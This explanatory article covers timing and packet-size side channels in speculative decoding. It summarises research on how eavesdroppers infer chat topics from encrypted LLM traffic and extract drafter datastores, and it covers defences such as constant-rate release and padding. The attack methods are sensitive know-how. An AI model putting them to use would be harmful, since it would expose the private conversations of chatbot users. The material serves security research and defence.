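# How speculative decoding leaks the text a language model generates

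## How speculative decoding makes a reply arrive in uneven steps

Speculative decoding makes a large language model write faster. The model normally runs once for each small piece of text it produces. With speculative decoding, a faster method guesses the next few pieces, the large model checks them all in a single run, and the server keeps the guesses that pass. The reply reads the same and often arrives two or three times sooner. It also arrives unevenly, because easy passages come several pieces at a time and hard ones come one by one. Encryption does not hide this rhythm. Since 2024, security researchers have shown that an eavesdropper can use it to work out what someone is asking a chatbot about, and that an ordinary user can extract the stored text that one system takes its guesses from.

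### One token at a time

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the server draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the server takes the most probable token. The server then adds the token to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens needs 300 runs, and no run can begin before the previous one has finished.

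Checking whether a model would have written five given tokens takes about as long as writing one, because a single run over a stretch of text yields the model's probabilities at every position. Carlini and Nasr (2024) start from this difference between checking and writing in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, which presents the first timing attacks on fast text generation.

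Checking a few guessed tokens takes little extra time because the graphics processor spends most of a single-token run fetching the model from memory. *Why is Speculative Decoding Fast?* (Barrow, 2026) gives the example of a model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The processor has to fetch all 27 billion for every run, and its arithmetic units can process a few extra tokens while they would otherwise be waiting. Speculative decoding does more arithmetic per token than ordinary decoding, because the work on rejected guesses is wasted, but it is still faster because it uses this idle time.

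OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all stream their replies, sending text as soon as it is generated so that the user can start reading. The timing of the network traffic therefore reflects the timing of generation. Little of this would show from outside if the server held the reply back until it was complete.

### One step of drafting and checking

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, Google, 2022) took the idea from computer processors, which often start on an instruction before they know whether the program will need it. It reports a speed-up of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, DeepMind, 2023), published a few months later, describes a very similar method that made a 70-billion-parameter model 2 to 2.5 times faster.

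The large model whose output the user is meant to receive is the target model. Whatever produces the guesses is the drafter, and the short run of guessed tokens is the draft. One round of drafting and checking, a step, goes as follows for a draft of γ tokens:

1. The drafter proposes γ tokens one after another. The server records the probability q(x) that the drafter gave to each token x.
2. The target model runs once over the text with the draft attached. That run yields its own probability p(x) for every draft token, and also a full set of probabilities for the position after the last one.
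3. The server goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection it stops and throws away the rest of the draft, which continued from a word that is no longer there.
4. The server adds one token from the target model. If the whole draft passed, it draws this token from the target model's probabilities for the next position. If a token failed, it draws a replacement from what remains of p after subtracting q, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled up to sum to 1.

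Every step therefore yields at least one token and at most γ + 1. In Barrow's example, the prompt begins "The quick" and the draft continues "brown fox hopped". The target model accepts "brown" and "fox" and replaces "hopped" with "jumped", so one run of the target model produces three tokens.

Suppose the third word can only be "jumped", "hopped" or "ran". The drafter gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the target model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A guess of "jumped" always passes, because the target model rates it higher than the drafter did. "Hopped" passes one time in three and "ran" one time in two. After a rejection, the replacement is always "jumped", because no other word has any probability left over. "Jumped" therefore comes out with probability 0.5 from accepted guesses plus 0.3 from replacements, which equals the target model's 0.8. The output probabilities match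 the target model's for any pair of distributions, so a poor drafter slows generation but doesn't change those probabilities, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Any information that speculation reveals comes from how tokens are grouped into steps.

### How many tokens a step yields

In the example the draft word passes with probability 0.7, which is what one gets by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and adding them up: 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1. This is the acceptance rate,

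α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It equals 1 when drafter and target model agree completely and 0 when they have no token in common. Kobus and Gündüz (2025), in *Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races*, write the same quantity as one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.

To get from one token to a whole step, Leviathan and colleagues make a simplifying assumption: α is the same at every position, and each acceptance is independent of the others. A step then yields more than j tokens exactly when the first j draft tokens all pass, which has probability α^j. Summing over j from 0 to γ gives the expected number of tokens per step:

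1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

For a draft of four tokens with α = 0.8, the chance that the first token fails is 0.2. The chance that exactly one token passes is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The chances for two and three tokens follow the same pattern, and the chance that all four pass is 0.8⁴ = 0.410. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for text that the drafter predicts badly, with α = 0.3.

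| Accepted tokens | Tokens from the step | Chance at α = 0.8 | Chance at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.160 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.128 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.102 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.410 | 0.008 |
| Mean tokens per step | | 3.36 | 1.43 |

The easy text averages a little over twice as many tokens per step as the hard text, but the distributions differ far more. Full five-token steps are the most common outcome in the easy text and make up less than 1% of steps in the hard text, so a few steps are often enough to tell the two apart.

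The time a step takes hardly depends on how many draft tokens pass, because the drafter has to write all γ tokens and the target model has to check them either way. If one run of the drafter takes a fraction c of the time of a target-model run, a step lasts as long as γc + 1 target-model runs, and the speed-up is the mean in the table divided by γc + 1. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, put c at about 12.5% when a 1-billion-parameter model drafts for a 70-billion one, and at an estimated 37.5% when a 0.6-billion model drafts for an 8-billion one. At α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the speed-up is 2.2 times for the first pairing and only 1.3 times for the second. With a fixed draft length, steps therefore come at fairly regular intervals, but the number of tokens in each step varies.

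Assuming a constant α is convenient but wrong, as Leviathan and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues measured the variation by letting several drafters propose up to 20 tokens at every position of a reply and counting how many tokens each step would have yielded. On code-editing tasks with a 70-billion-parameter target model, the average number of tokens per step ranged across requests from 1.1 to 15.0 when the drafter reused phrases from earlier text, and from 5.6 to 18.3 when it was a small model. Drafts in real systems are usually much shorter than 20 tokens, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a server would send.

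The acceptance rate also changes within one reply. On hard science questions, the phrase-reusing drafter's rate rose as the target model's reasoning went on and began to repeat itself, then fell towards the end, probably because the model had started writing its final answer. The rate can also change within one draft. In a model with built-in guessing layers, it dropped from 0.92 for the first draft token to 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third.

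Li, Chen and Li (2025), in *Semi-Clairvoyant Scheduling of Speculative Decoding Requests to Minimize LLM Inference Latency*, found that a request's acceptance rate fluctuates early on and then settles, in one example after about 150 tokens. This is some evidence that the steps become more even. But they plotted a running average over everything generated so far, which tends to flatten as a reply gets longer even if single steps remain irregular. Their plot does show different requests settling at different levels.

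An eavesdropper can learn something about a reply from its step counts because α depends on the text. If α were constant and every acceptance an independent draw, the replies to any two questions would produce step counts with the same statistics, and nobody could learn anything from them.

### Where drafts come from, and who uses them

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, the other main study of this leak, sort drafters into roughly three families.

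The oldest kind of drafter is a separate, smaller model, often from the same family as the target model. It generates its guesses one token at a time, but much faster than the target model would.

Self-drafting needs no second model. Medusa and EAGLE attach small trained layers to the target model to predict upcoming tokens, while lookahead decoding reuses short phrases cached during generation. In multi-token prediction (MTP), a newer related method, developers train the prediction layers together with the model itself.

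Retrieval methods copy their guesses from existing text. REST searches a store of text, called the speculation datastore, for a passage that matches the latest tokens and proposes the tokens that followed it. A simpler variant, called n-gram or prompt lookup, searches only the current conversation.

Support for these methods is now routine. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four widely used packages for running models on a server that have speculation built in (vLLM, SGLang, Hugging Face's package and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM). It also cites reports from Google that the company uses speculation in its search engine's AI Overviews and with its Gemma 4 models. *Speculative Decoding* (Samarin, 2026) counts EAGLE-3 and MTP among the designs that have become the industry standard, along with DFlash and DSpark, two newer designs that draft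 a block of tokens at once. The drafters that vLLM (2026) measured on AMD hardware in August were those four and a Gemma-specific form of MTP. SGLang's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* recommends EAGLE-3 and includes a benchmark in which it speeds up an 8-billion-parameter model from 158 to 373 tokens per second.

A server whose software supports speculation may not be using it. In both vLLM and SGLang the operator has to switch it on, and vLLM's manual page, *Speculative Decoding*, presents it as a tool for light to medium traffic. Speculation relies on idle processor capacity, which a busy server fills by running many users' requests together in one batch, so the guesses compete with real work. Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE's speedup on one task fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the batch grew from 1 request to 128. Barrow notes that vLLM has had a setting that turns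 speculation off above a chosen batch size. A service may therefore speculate at night but not at noon, and an outsider can't tell from the software's feature list whether a given reply used speculation.

### What shows from outside

A step trace lists the number of tokens each step yields over a whole reply. The two sentences below and their traces are invented. The draft length is four, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token, though real models split text less neatly. A slash marks the end of a step.

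| Sentence, divided into steps | Step trace |
|---|---|
| Monday , / Tuesday , Wednesday , Thursday / , Friday , Saturday and / Sunday are / the days of the week / . | 2, 5, 5, 2, 5, 1 |
| My / aunt / Ottilie / traded / her accordion / for three / geese / , a cracked / barometer / and some / advice / about Norwegian / plumbing / . | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 |

Both sentences have twenty tokens. The first takes six steps and the second fourteen, so at 40 milliseconds a step they take 240 and 560 milliseconds. In the fourth step of the first sentence, the drafter would have predicted a full stop after "Sunday", but the target model continued with "are", so the step ended at two tokens.

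What an observer sees on the network depends on how the server packs its output. Many servers put everything from one step into one packet, so a step that produces more tokens makes a larger packet. Encryption hides a packet's content but not its size. The days of the week would go out as six packets, three of them large, and the aunt's sentence as fourteen mostly small ones. Packet size only roughly indicates the number of tokens, because a long word takes more bytes than a comma. In one reply generated with lookahead decoding, Wei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.747 between packet size and tokens per step, where 1 would be a perfect match.

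Other servers send each token in its own packet. Each sentence then produces twenty packets, and the difference is in the inter-arrival time, the gap between one packet and the next. Tokens from the same step leave almost together, and then nothing comes until the target model finishes its next run. The days of the week arrive in six bunches and the aunt's sentence in fourteen. An observer can often recover the steps from this timing. Wei and colleagues, who describe ChatGPT as sending tokens separately, altered a vLLM server to do the same and recovered the steps by adding up the sizes of all packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. This works as long as the steps are further apart than that.

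Timing is a noisier signal than packet size because network delays and other customers' requests disturb it. All requests in a batch share each step, and as *FactorSpec* (2026) explains, the server checks drafts of the same length for every request, so the wait between two bunches of tokens depends on the work of the whole batch. In an example from *Cadence* (Kozyrakis, 2026), SGLang's default speculation raised total output by 13% in one step with 112 requests, but left 26% of the requests slower than they would have been without it. Other requests can lengthen the gaps in a reply, but they don't change how many of its own draft tokens pass, so packet sizes are more reliable on a crowded server.

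### Two attackers

The network observer sees the size and timing of encrypted packets but not their content. Carlini and Nasr consider observers such as a dishonest internet provider, a compromised router on the path, or another device on the same wireless network. They count an attack as successful if the arrival times let the attacker answer a yes-or-no question of their choice about the conversation more reliably than random guessing. The question might be whether the conversation concerns medical advice or contains the number 527.

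An observer of this kind can also be a customer who sends known prompts to the same service in advance, records the traces, and later matches a victim's trace against them. This method, called fingerprinting, depends on the same prompt giving a similar trace each time. A high temperature makes that less likely, because different wording produces different steps. Temperature 0 helps but doesn't guarantee a repeat. With speculation switched off and the same prompts, Liu and colleagues saw the average reply length vary between 674 and 737 tokens as the batch size changed, which they attributed to rounding differences when the hardware computes in parallel. Carlini and Nasr also consider a stronger observer who can insert text into the victim's messages but still sees only the timing of the replies. A company whose app passes its users' questions on to another firm's model would be in that position.

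An ordinary user can carry out the attack without seeing anyone else's traffic, by sending prompts and noting which tokens of the reply arrive together. When several tokens arrive in one step, all but the last came from the draft, so the user learns which tokens the drafter guessed correctly. If the drafter retrieves its guesses from a datastore, those tokens were in it, and the leak harms the operator or whoever wrote the stored text.

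## Telling topics apart by timing on open-source servers

In October 2024 Carlini and Nasr showed that packet arrival times alone can reveal which of two things a user is asking about. They ran the server themselves, so they knew which method it used to speed up generation. These tests predate most of the drafters that servers use today, but they show the timing leak in its simplest form. Carlini and Nasr also attacked commercial models and extracted secrets from prompts in the same paper.

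### The server and the observer

The server ran FastChat, which the paper describes as the most popular package for serving language models over a network. FastChat uses unencrypted HTTP, so an Nginx proxy in front of it encrypted the traffic, as a commercial service would. The simulated user ran in a container on a separate cloud machine. The observer captured every packet to or from that machine, picked out the model's traffic by address and port, and kept only the inter-arrival times.

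The experiment limited each reply to 150 tokens. Otherwise, the attack could have identified questions with short answers by counting packets, without using speed.

Before the attack, the observer sends 100 queries and fits a Gaussian mixture model to the gaps between packets for each of the two candidate topics. This kind of model describes data as a weighted sum of bell curves, which suits the gaps because they fall into two clusters, short ones within a step and long ones between steps. The more draft tokens the server accepts, the more weight the short-gap curve gets. The observer then calculates which topic's model better fits the gaps in the victim's reply.

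Carlini and Nasr ran the tests on five methods.

| Method | Where the guesses come from |
|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | A small separate model |
| SpecInfer | Several small models, whose guesses form a tree of alternatives that the target model checks in one run |
| Medusa | Extra prediction layers on the target model |
| Lookahead decoding | Short phrases cached during generation |
| Consistency language models | The target model itself, with extra training so that it can guess a block of tokens and correct it in a few runs |

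The paper's overview of methods marks these five as tested. Its description of the experiment names six, omitting lookahead decoding and adding speculative streaming and parallel decoding. But the overview marks the code for those two as not public, and the conclusion that they would also leak is based only on their published algorithms.

### Numbers in order and numbers at random

In the simplest test, the user sends either "generate the first 50 numbers in order" or "generate a sequence of 50 random numbers", and the observer has to tell which prompt it was. The observer was right almost every time with all five methods.

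The two prompts differ about as much as possible in how predictable their outputs are. After "17, 18, 19" almost any drafter will propose 20, 21 and 22, and the target model will accept them. After "83, 4, 57" the target model will probably pick a different number from the drafter's, which ends the step.

At the acceptance rates used earlier, 0.8 for easy text and 0.3 for hard text with drafts of four tokens, a 150-token reply takes about 45 steps if the text is easy and about 105 if it is hard. Chance would move the easy count by about three steps from one reply to the next and the hard count by five or six, so the two ranges would rarely overlap. An observer would not need a mixture model here because, as Carlini and Nasr note, comparing the average gap with a threshold is enough when one query is consistently faster.

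A reply speeds up when the drafter and the target model agree. They usually agree because the text is predictable, but they can also agree when it isn't. Suppose both models spread their probability evenly over the same hundred numbers. If the drafter samples its guess from that distribution, the server always accepts it, because p(x)/q(x) is 1 for every number. Many drafters instead propose their single most likely token, which the server accepts only as often as the target model would have chosen it, one time in a hundred in this example.

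In practice, predictability is a good guide to how many drafted tokens the target model accepts. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) compares ten benchmarks by entropy, which measures how widely the target model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy and acceptance had a correlation of −0.84 to −0.86 for three current drafters, EAGLE-3, DFlash and DSpark.

### Medical advice and coding help

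Carlini and Nasr point out that an eavesdropper seldom knows that a victim will send one of exactly two messages, so their second test is somewhat closer to real use. They wrote a set of opening messages that either listed symptoms and asked for medical advice or described a programming task and asked for help. ChatGPT then played the user for eight rounds, answering each reply from the model under attack. The observer timed only that model. Carlini and Nasr fitted the classifier on one set of conversations and ran the attack on new ones.

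After ten messages, the attack identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the method. It was considerably less accurate with only the first reply.

Timing more replies helps an observer identify the topic because a small difference in speed adds up faster than the random variation does. In an invented example, coding replies have an acceptance rate of 0.70 and medical replies 0.65, again with drafts of four tokens. A 150-token reply then takes about 54 steps for coding and 59 for medicine, and either figure varies randomly by four or five steps. An observer who counts the steps in a single reply would name the right topic about 73% of the time. Over nine replies, the difference between the topics grows ninefold but the random variation only threefold, which raises the success rate to about 97%.

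Real differences between kinds of text are often larger than that. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) measured current models with drafts of three tokens, so a step could yield at most four. With EAGLE-3 drafting for Llama 3.3 70B, a step averaged 3.00 tokens for coding, 2.35 for question answering and 2.04 for roleplay. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) found that every drafter tested had fewer tokens accepted in conversation than in code. The gap was widest for a DFlash drafter trained for a coding model, which had 5.9 tokens accepted per step on code and 2.0 to 3.0 on conversation. Neither paper tested medical questions separately, so these figures only make it plausible that medical and coding replies differ in the same way.

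Code does not always have a higher acceptance rate than chat. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a rate of 0.565 for chat and 0.538 for code, although the target model was less certain of its next token in chat. This makes little difference to the attack, because the observer has measured the same server beforehand and needs only a stable difference between topics, in either direction.

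Some of the five methods leaked much more than others, but Carlini and Nasr warn against using their results to rank them. Several methods need a specially trained model, and the models they used did not all start from the same base model, so the differences in leakage may come partly from the models. Tokens per step can also depend heavily on the model. In *SPEED-Bench*, EAGLE-3 averaged 3.00 tokens per step on coding with Llama 3.3 70B but 2.26 with Qwen3 235B. Changing the drafter can reverse the order of topics. On Llama 3.3 70B, multilingual text was the best category for a simple phrase-lookup drafter and the worst for EAGLE-3.

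### Two topics, even odds and a quiet server

The attack only had to choose between medicine and coding. A real user might ask about anything, and a classifier with two options will assign a question about tax law to one of them. More options make the task harder. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted encrypted replies into six categories, such as summarisation, code and mathematics, and were right 76.7% of the time on average, against about 17% for guessing. They also used packet sizes and total traffic, which Carlini and Nasr had deliberately excluded, and their observer still knew all six categories in advance.

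The two topics were also equally likely, which makes any attack look more reliable than it would be if the target topic were rare. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of conversation. If half of all conversations are medical, 95% of those it flags as medical really are. If only 1% are medical, then out of 10,000 conversations it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so about five out of six flags are false.

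A strong enough signal can reveal even a rare topic. McDonald and Bar Or (*Whisper Leak*, 2025) tried to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from the traffic of 28 commercially hosted models. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic, an observer could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 of the models. They extrapolated this from much smaller test sets, and it relies mostly on packet sizes. On their measure of accuracy, where guessing scores about 50%, classifiers typically scored about 97% with packet sizes and only about 70% with timing alone. An observer limited to timing would probably do much worse at finding a rare topic than the 2024 laboratory results suggest.

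Carlini and Nasr ran their tests on a server without heavy traffic from other customers. On a busy server, other requests lengthen the gaps, so gaps recorded in the morning may not match those in the afternoon. When Wei and colleagues tried the timing signal on a remote vLLM server with 50 possible questions, it identified at most 14.4% of them. Under simulated heavy load, that fell to 6.4%, compared with 2% for guessing. Choosing among 50 options is much harder than choosing between two, so the 14.4% doesn't contradict Carlini and Nasr's results, but the drop under load shows how much those results depend on a quiet server.

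### Releasing tokens at a constant rate

Carlini and Nasr propose a defence in which the server sends one token at a fixed interval. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, which uses bandwidth. If several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest, which delays the reply. The gaps between messages are then all the same, so a timing attack has nothing to measure. The empty messages would need to be the same size as the real ones, since an observer could otherwise pick them out.

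The extra bandwidth and delay from this defence depend on the interval between messages. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases bandwidth by 50% to 300%, because many of the messages are empty. At 80 milliseconds, the extra bandwidth falls below 10%, but each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds later. These figures were calculated from the packet delays in GPT-4o's replies in several languages, not measured on a server running the defence.

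McDonald and Bar Or prefer to insert fake packets at random moments, because this lets real tokens go out as soon as they are ready. The fake packets typically double or triple the traffic and protect less. In their tests, this defence lowered the score of timing attacks by at most about eight percentage points, and it made no difference for one model. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared defences that hide packet timing and sizes to different degrees, and likewise found that better protection means either slower responses or more bandwidth.

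The 80-millisecond interval suited GPT-4o in 2024, but it would greatly slow the open models that Ma and colleagues measured in 2026. Ten of the eleven could serve 64 requests at once on a single graphics processor, and even at that load they averaged less than 60 milliseconds per token without speculation. When serving one user, Gemma 4 31B, the largest model without a mixture-of-experts design, took 33.2 milliseconds per token without speculation and 7.8 with it. A 300-token reply from it would take about 10 seconds without speculation, a little over 2 with it, and 24 if the server released one token every 80 milliseconds. An operator could choose a shorter interval to keep more of the speedup, but the server would then send empty messages whenever the text is hard to guess.

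## Timing patterns in ChatGPT, Claude and other hosted models

Carlini and Nasr knew which method produced the guesses on their own server, but not which method OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used, or whether they used one at all. They left that question open and measured how much they could learn from the timing of models from 2023 and 2024.

### GPT-4 gets faster on easy text

The first test measured how long GPT-4 took to produce the first 100 tokens of a reply. An easy prompt asked it to count from 1 to 100, and a hard one asked for a program that checks whether a number is prime. The June 2023 release took equally long on both. OpenAI then released previews of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and January 2024, at half the price, and the preview model answered easy prompts 10% faster than hard ones. The final GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, answered easy prompts twice as fast as hard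 ones.

Speculative decoding could easily produce a twofold difference in speed. If the target model accepts nearly every guess while counting, drafts of four tokens yield about five tokens per step. Writing a program at half that speed means producing 2.5 tokens per step, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 0.65. Gaps of that size also occur on systems known to use speculative decoding. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary prompts as a baseline. The target model accepted about 6 draft tokens per step on maths problems and code, but only 2.5 on news summaries.

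But techniques other than drafting can make easy text faster. Carlini and Nasr also list mixture of depths, in which developers train a model to skip some of its layers when a token is easy. Such a model would pass the same test without drafting anything.

The main attack reused the prompts asking for 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. The researchers sent each prompt 250 times, fitted the same Gaussian mixture model as before, and tested it on 500 new queries. On GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that leaked least, the attack identified the right prompt 94.7% of the time. With a stricter threshold, it still detected half of the target replies with no false positives.

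The two kinds of reply ran at a similar pace for roughly the first 50 tokens. After that, the ordered numbers began to arrive in a pattern of one delayed token followed by two very fast ones, while the random numbers continued as before. Carlini and Nasr conclude that the server had switched to a different way of generating text.

Accepted drafts may explain the pattern, since a step with two accepted tokens would produce one slow token and two fast ones. The late start is harder to explain. By the 50th token, the model had counted to roughly 17 to 25, depending on how it splits commas and spaces, and any drafter could have continued the sequence long before then. Some other rule on the server probably determined when the pattern began.

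### Claude 3 puts several tokens in a packet

Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, at first seemed to leak very little. Timing alone identified the right prompt 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The cause was that Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, and the grouping varied between replies. If the server sends tokens 5 and 6 separately in one reply and together in the next, every later packet is one place out, so the classifier compares the wait before token 20 in one reply with the wait before token 21 in the other. A few such merges are enough to scramble the comparison.

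Carlini and Nasr solved the problem by using packet sizes to count the tokens in each packet. Each token travelled inside its own block of formatting, about 150 bytes long. A token is usually only a few bytes, so the packet sizes fell into clearly separate clusters for one token, two tokens, three tokens and so on. They fitted a bell curve to each cluster and assigned every packet to the curve that matched it best. From the token counts, they worked out the gaps between tokens instead of packets. Two replies to the same prompt now had matching traces, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

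These token counts don't show how many tokens each decoding step produced, because the same prompt gave differently merged packets. Something other than the text was affecting the merging, probably buffering on the server or in the network. The timing was more useful because it repeated from one reply to the next, so it must have depended on the text. Speculative decoding would have this effect, but the test can't distinguish it from any other method that speeds up easy text.

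Within each family, larger models leaked more. GPT-4 leaked more than GPT-3.5, and Claude 3 Opus leaked more than the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. Later releases of GPT-4 also leaked more than earlier ones. Carlini and Nasr take a model's release date as a rough guide to how much work had gone into making it fast, which would explain why later releases leaked more. Larger models may leak more because they leave longer gaps between tokens, and a few milliseconds of network delay disturb a long gap less than a short one.

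### Signatures that expire

Fingerprinting works only if the service stays the same between the recording and the attack. Carlini and Nasr trained the attack on one day and repeated it for a month on four models. It kept working on Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet but slowly got worse on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

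Carlini and Nasr offer two explanations for the slow decline: OpenAI made frequent small changes, or the number of people using the model changed. The decline isn't evidence for or against speculative decoding, because heavier traffic lengthens the gaps whether or not a server speculates. A change in traffic would still fit speculation well, since its speedup often shrinks on a busy server, as Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026) also report in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*. Easy and hard replies would then become more alike in speed at busy times.

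### The ChatGPT website

Carlini and Nasr also attacked the ChatGPT website by automating a browser. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for three-paragraph stories in ten languages, 300 times per language, and asked them 40 questions about programming or medicine, 20 times each. They discarded replies shorter than 400 packets and kept only the first 400 packets of the rest, so they could not tell replies apart by length.

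The Gaussian mixture method succeeded less than 30% of the time here. A small neural network trained on both the gaps and the packet sizes did much better.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming or medicine | 50% | 79% | 82% |
| One of ten languages | 10% | 49% | 48% |

The attack needed only one reply to identify the topic. However, Carlini and Nasr don't mention testing on a separate set of questions, so the network may have learned to recognise some of the 40 questions instead of the topics.

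The language results probably depend heavily on packet size. The network was best at German, Russian and Chinese. In the usual encoding of text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Chinese character three. Even without speculative decoding, a server would send larger packets for a Russian word than for an English word with the same number of letters. German needs another explanation, such as longer words or a drafter that predicts German less well. Because the network used both packet timing and size, we can't tell from its scores how much of its accuracy came from accepted tokens.

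### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025 by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, is the widest test of commercial services. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to each model 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They set the temperature to 1 and added extra spaces at random places in the prompts, so that a provider could not answer faster by reusing computation stored from an identical prompt.

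For each reply, they recorded the size and arrival time of every encrypted record. They then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. A classifier's score is about 50% if it guesses and 100% if it ranks every money-laundering question above every other. The table gives the results for one of the three, a recurrent neural network. The last row is the plain average over all 28 models.

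| Model and host | Estimated tokens per message | Timing only | Sizes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek | 1.0 | 59.7% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 75.4% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1.0 | 81.8% | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 82.4% | 76.3% | 83.1% |
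| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| All 28 models | | 71.1% | 89.4% | 90.4% |

Adding timing to sizes raised scores by only one percentage point on average. With sizes alone, 16 of the 28 models scored above 96% and the other 12 scored between 70% and 83%.

The highest scores don't require speculative decoding. When a server sends one token per message, the size of each message reveals the length of that token, and a reply about money laundering has a recognisable sequence of word lengths. McDonald and Bar Or also let the classifiers see nearly all of each reply, so the reply's length could help too. They say their attack does not rely only on fast-generation methods.

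In the two rows for GPT-4o mini, the model leaked far more through packet sizes at OpenAI than at Microsoft, and somewhat less through timing. Both hosts were given the same questions, so most of the difference must come from how each company ran the model and packed its output.

Timing alone still beat guessing on nearly every model. McDonald and Bar Or sent the questions in shuffled order, so busy periods could not have fallen mainly on one topic, and the signal must come from the replies. It may reflect accepted tokens, but it also reflects the number of messages in a reply and how the server groups tokens before sending them.

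### How far the rare-topic result can be trusted

McDonald and Bar Or projected how well an observer could pick out conversations about money laundering if they made up one in every 10,000. On 17 models, the observer could identify up to a fifth of these conversations without any false alarms. On eight of those 17, the observer could identify half without any false alarms.

For the remaining nine, the share of correct flags drops sharply when the observer tries to catch half of the conversations. It falls to 10.5% for each of four models and below 4% for the other five. The 10.5% results from a single false alarm among about 2,340 questions, a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions. That rate is equivalent to 4.3 false alarms among 10,000 questions. The observer catches the one real case half of the time, so the share of correct flags is 0.5 out of 4.8, or 10.5%.

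If the test sets were that small, "no false alarms" means none in about 2,340 tries, and the true rate could still be as high as one in 780 at 95% confidence. At that rate, if an observer flagged a fifth of the real cases, only about 1.5% of all their flags would be correct. The perfect scores are therefore compatible with an excellent attack and with one whose alarms would be mostly false. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the figures are projections and should be read cautiously.

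### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the attack in June 2025 and collected all their data before any fixes. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined to make changes, and several had not replied by November.

According to a Microsoft blog post, OpenAI added an "obfuscation" field to its streamed messages and filled it with random text of varying length, which hides the length of the tokens. Microsoft's Azure service copied this, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Microsoft tested the fix on Azure and no longer considers the attack a practical risk there. In the paper's test of GPT-4o mini on Azure, random padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, still far above guessing.

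Random padding doesn't change when a message leaves the server, so if a service uses speculative decoding and sends each token separately, an observer can still recover the decoding steps from the timing.

### Separating token counts from token lengths

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the best attempt to find out which signal a commercial service leaks. They separated the number of tokens that arrive together, which speculation affects, from the number of characters in those tokens, which it doesn't. They sent thousands of prompts to each service and trained a classifier to identify each conversation's subject from ten diseases or ten types of contract clause, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

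For comparison, they ran a vLLM server with speculative decoding turned on. The middle columns of the table give the classifier's accuracy with token counts alone, and the last two give its accuracy with both token counts and token lengths.

| Service | Counts only, medical | Counts only, legal | Lengths included, medical | Lengths included, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 API | 72.6% | 53.8% | 93.7% | 88.7% |
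| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| vLLM with speculation | 76.5% | 60.9% | 87.4% | 85.6% |

DeepSeek uses multi-token prediction, and its results are close to those of the vLLM server. Most of its packets held one, two or three tokens, and sending the same query twice gave nearly the same counts. Many of the three-token packets began a new line or list item, where the next few tokens are easy to guess. These results, together with what is known about DeepSeek's software, are good evidence that accepted tokens leak from a commercial service. Zhang and colleagues took the counts partly from the text of the replies, so an eavesdropper with only the encrypted packets might do somewhat worse.

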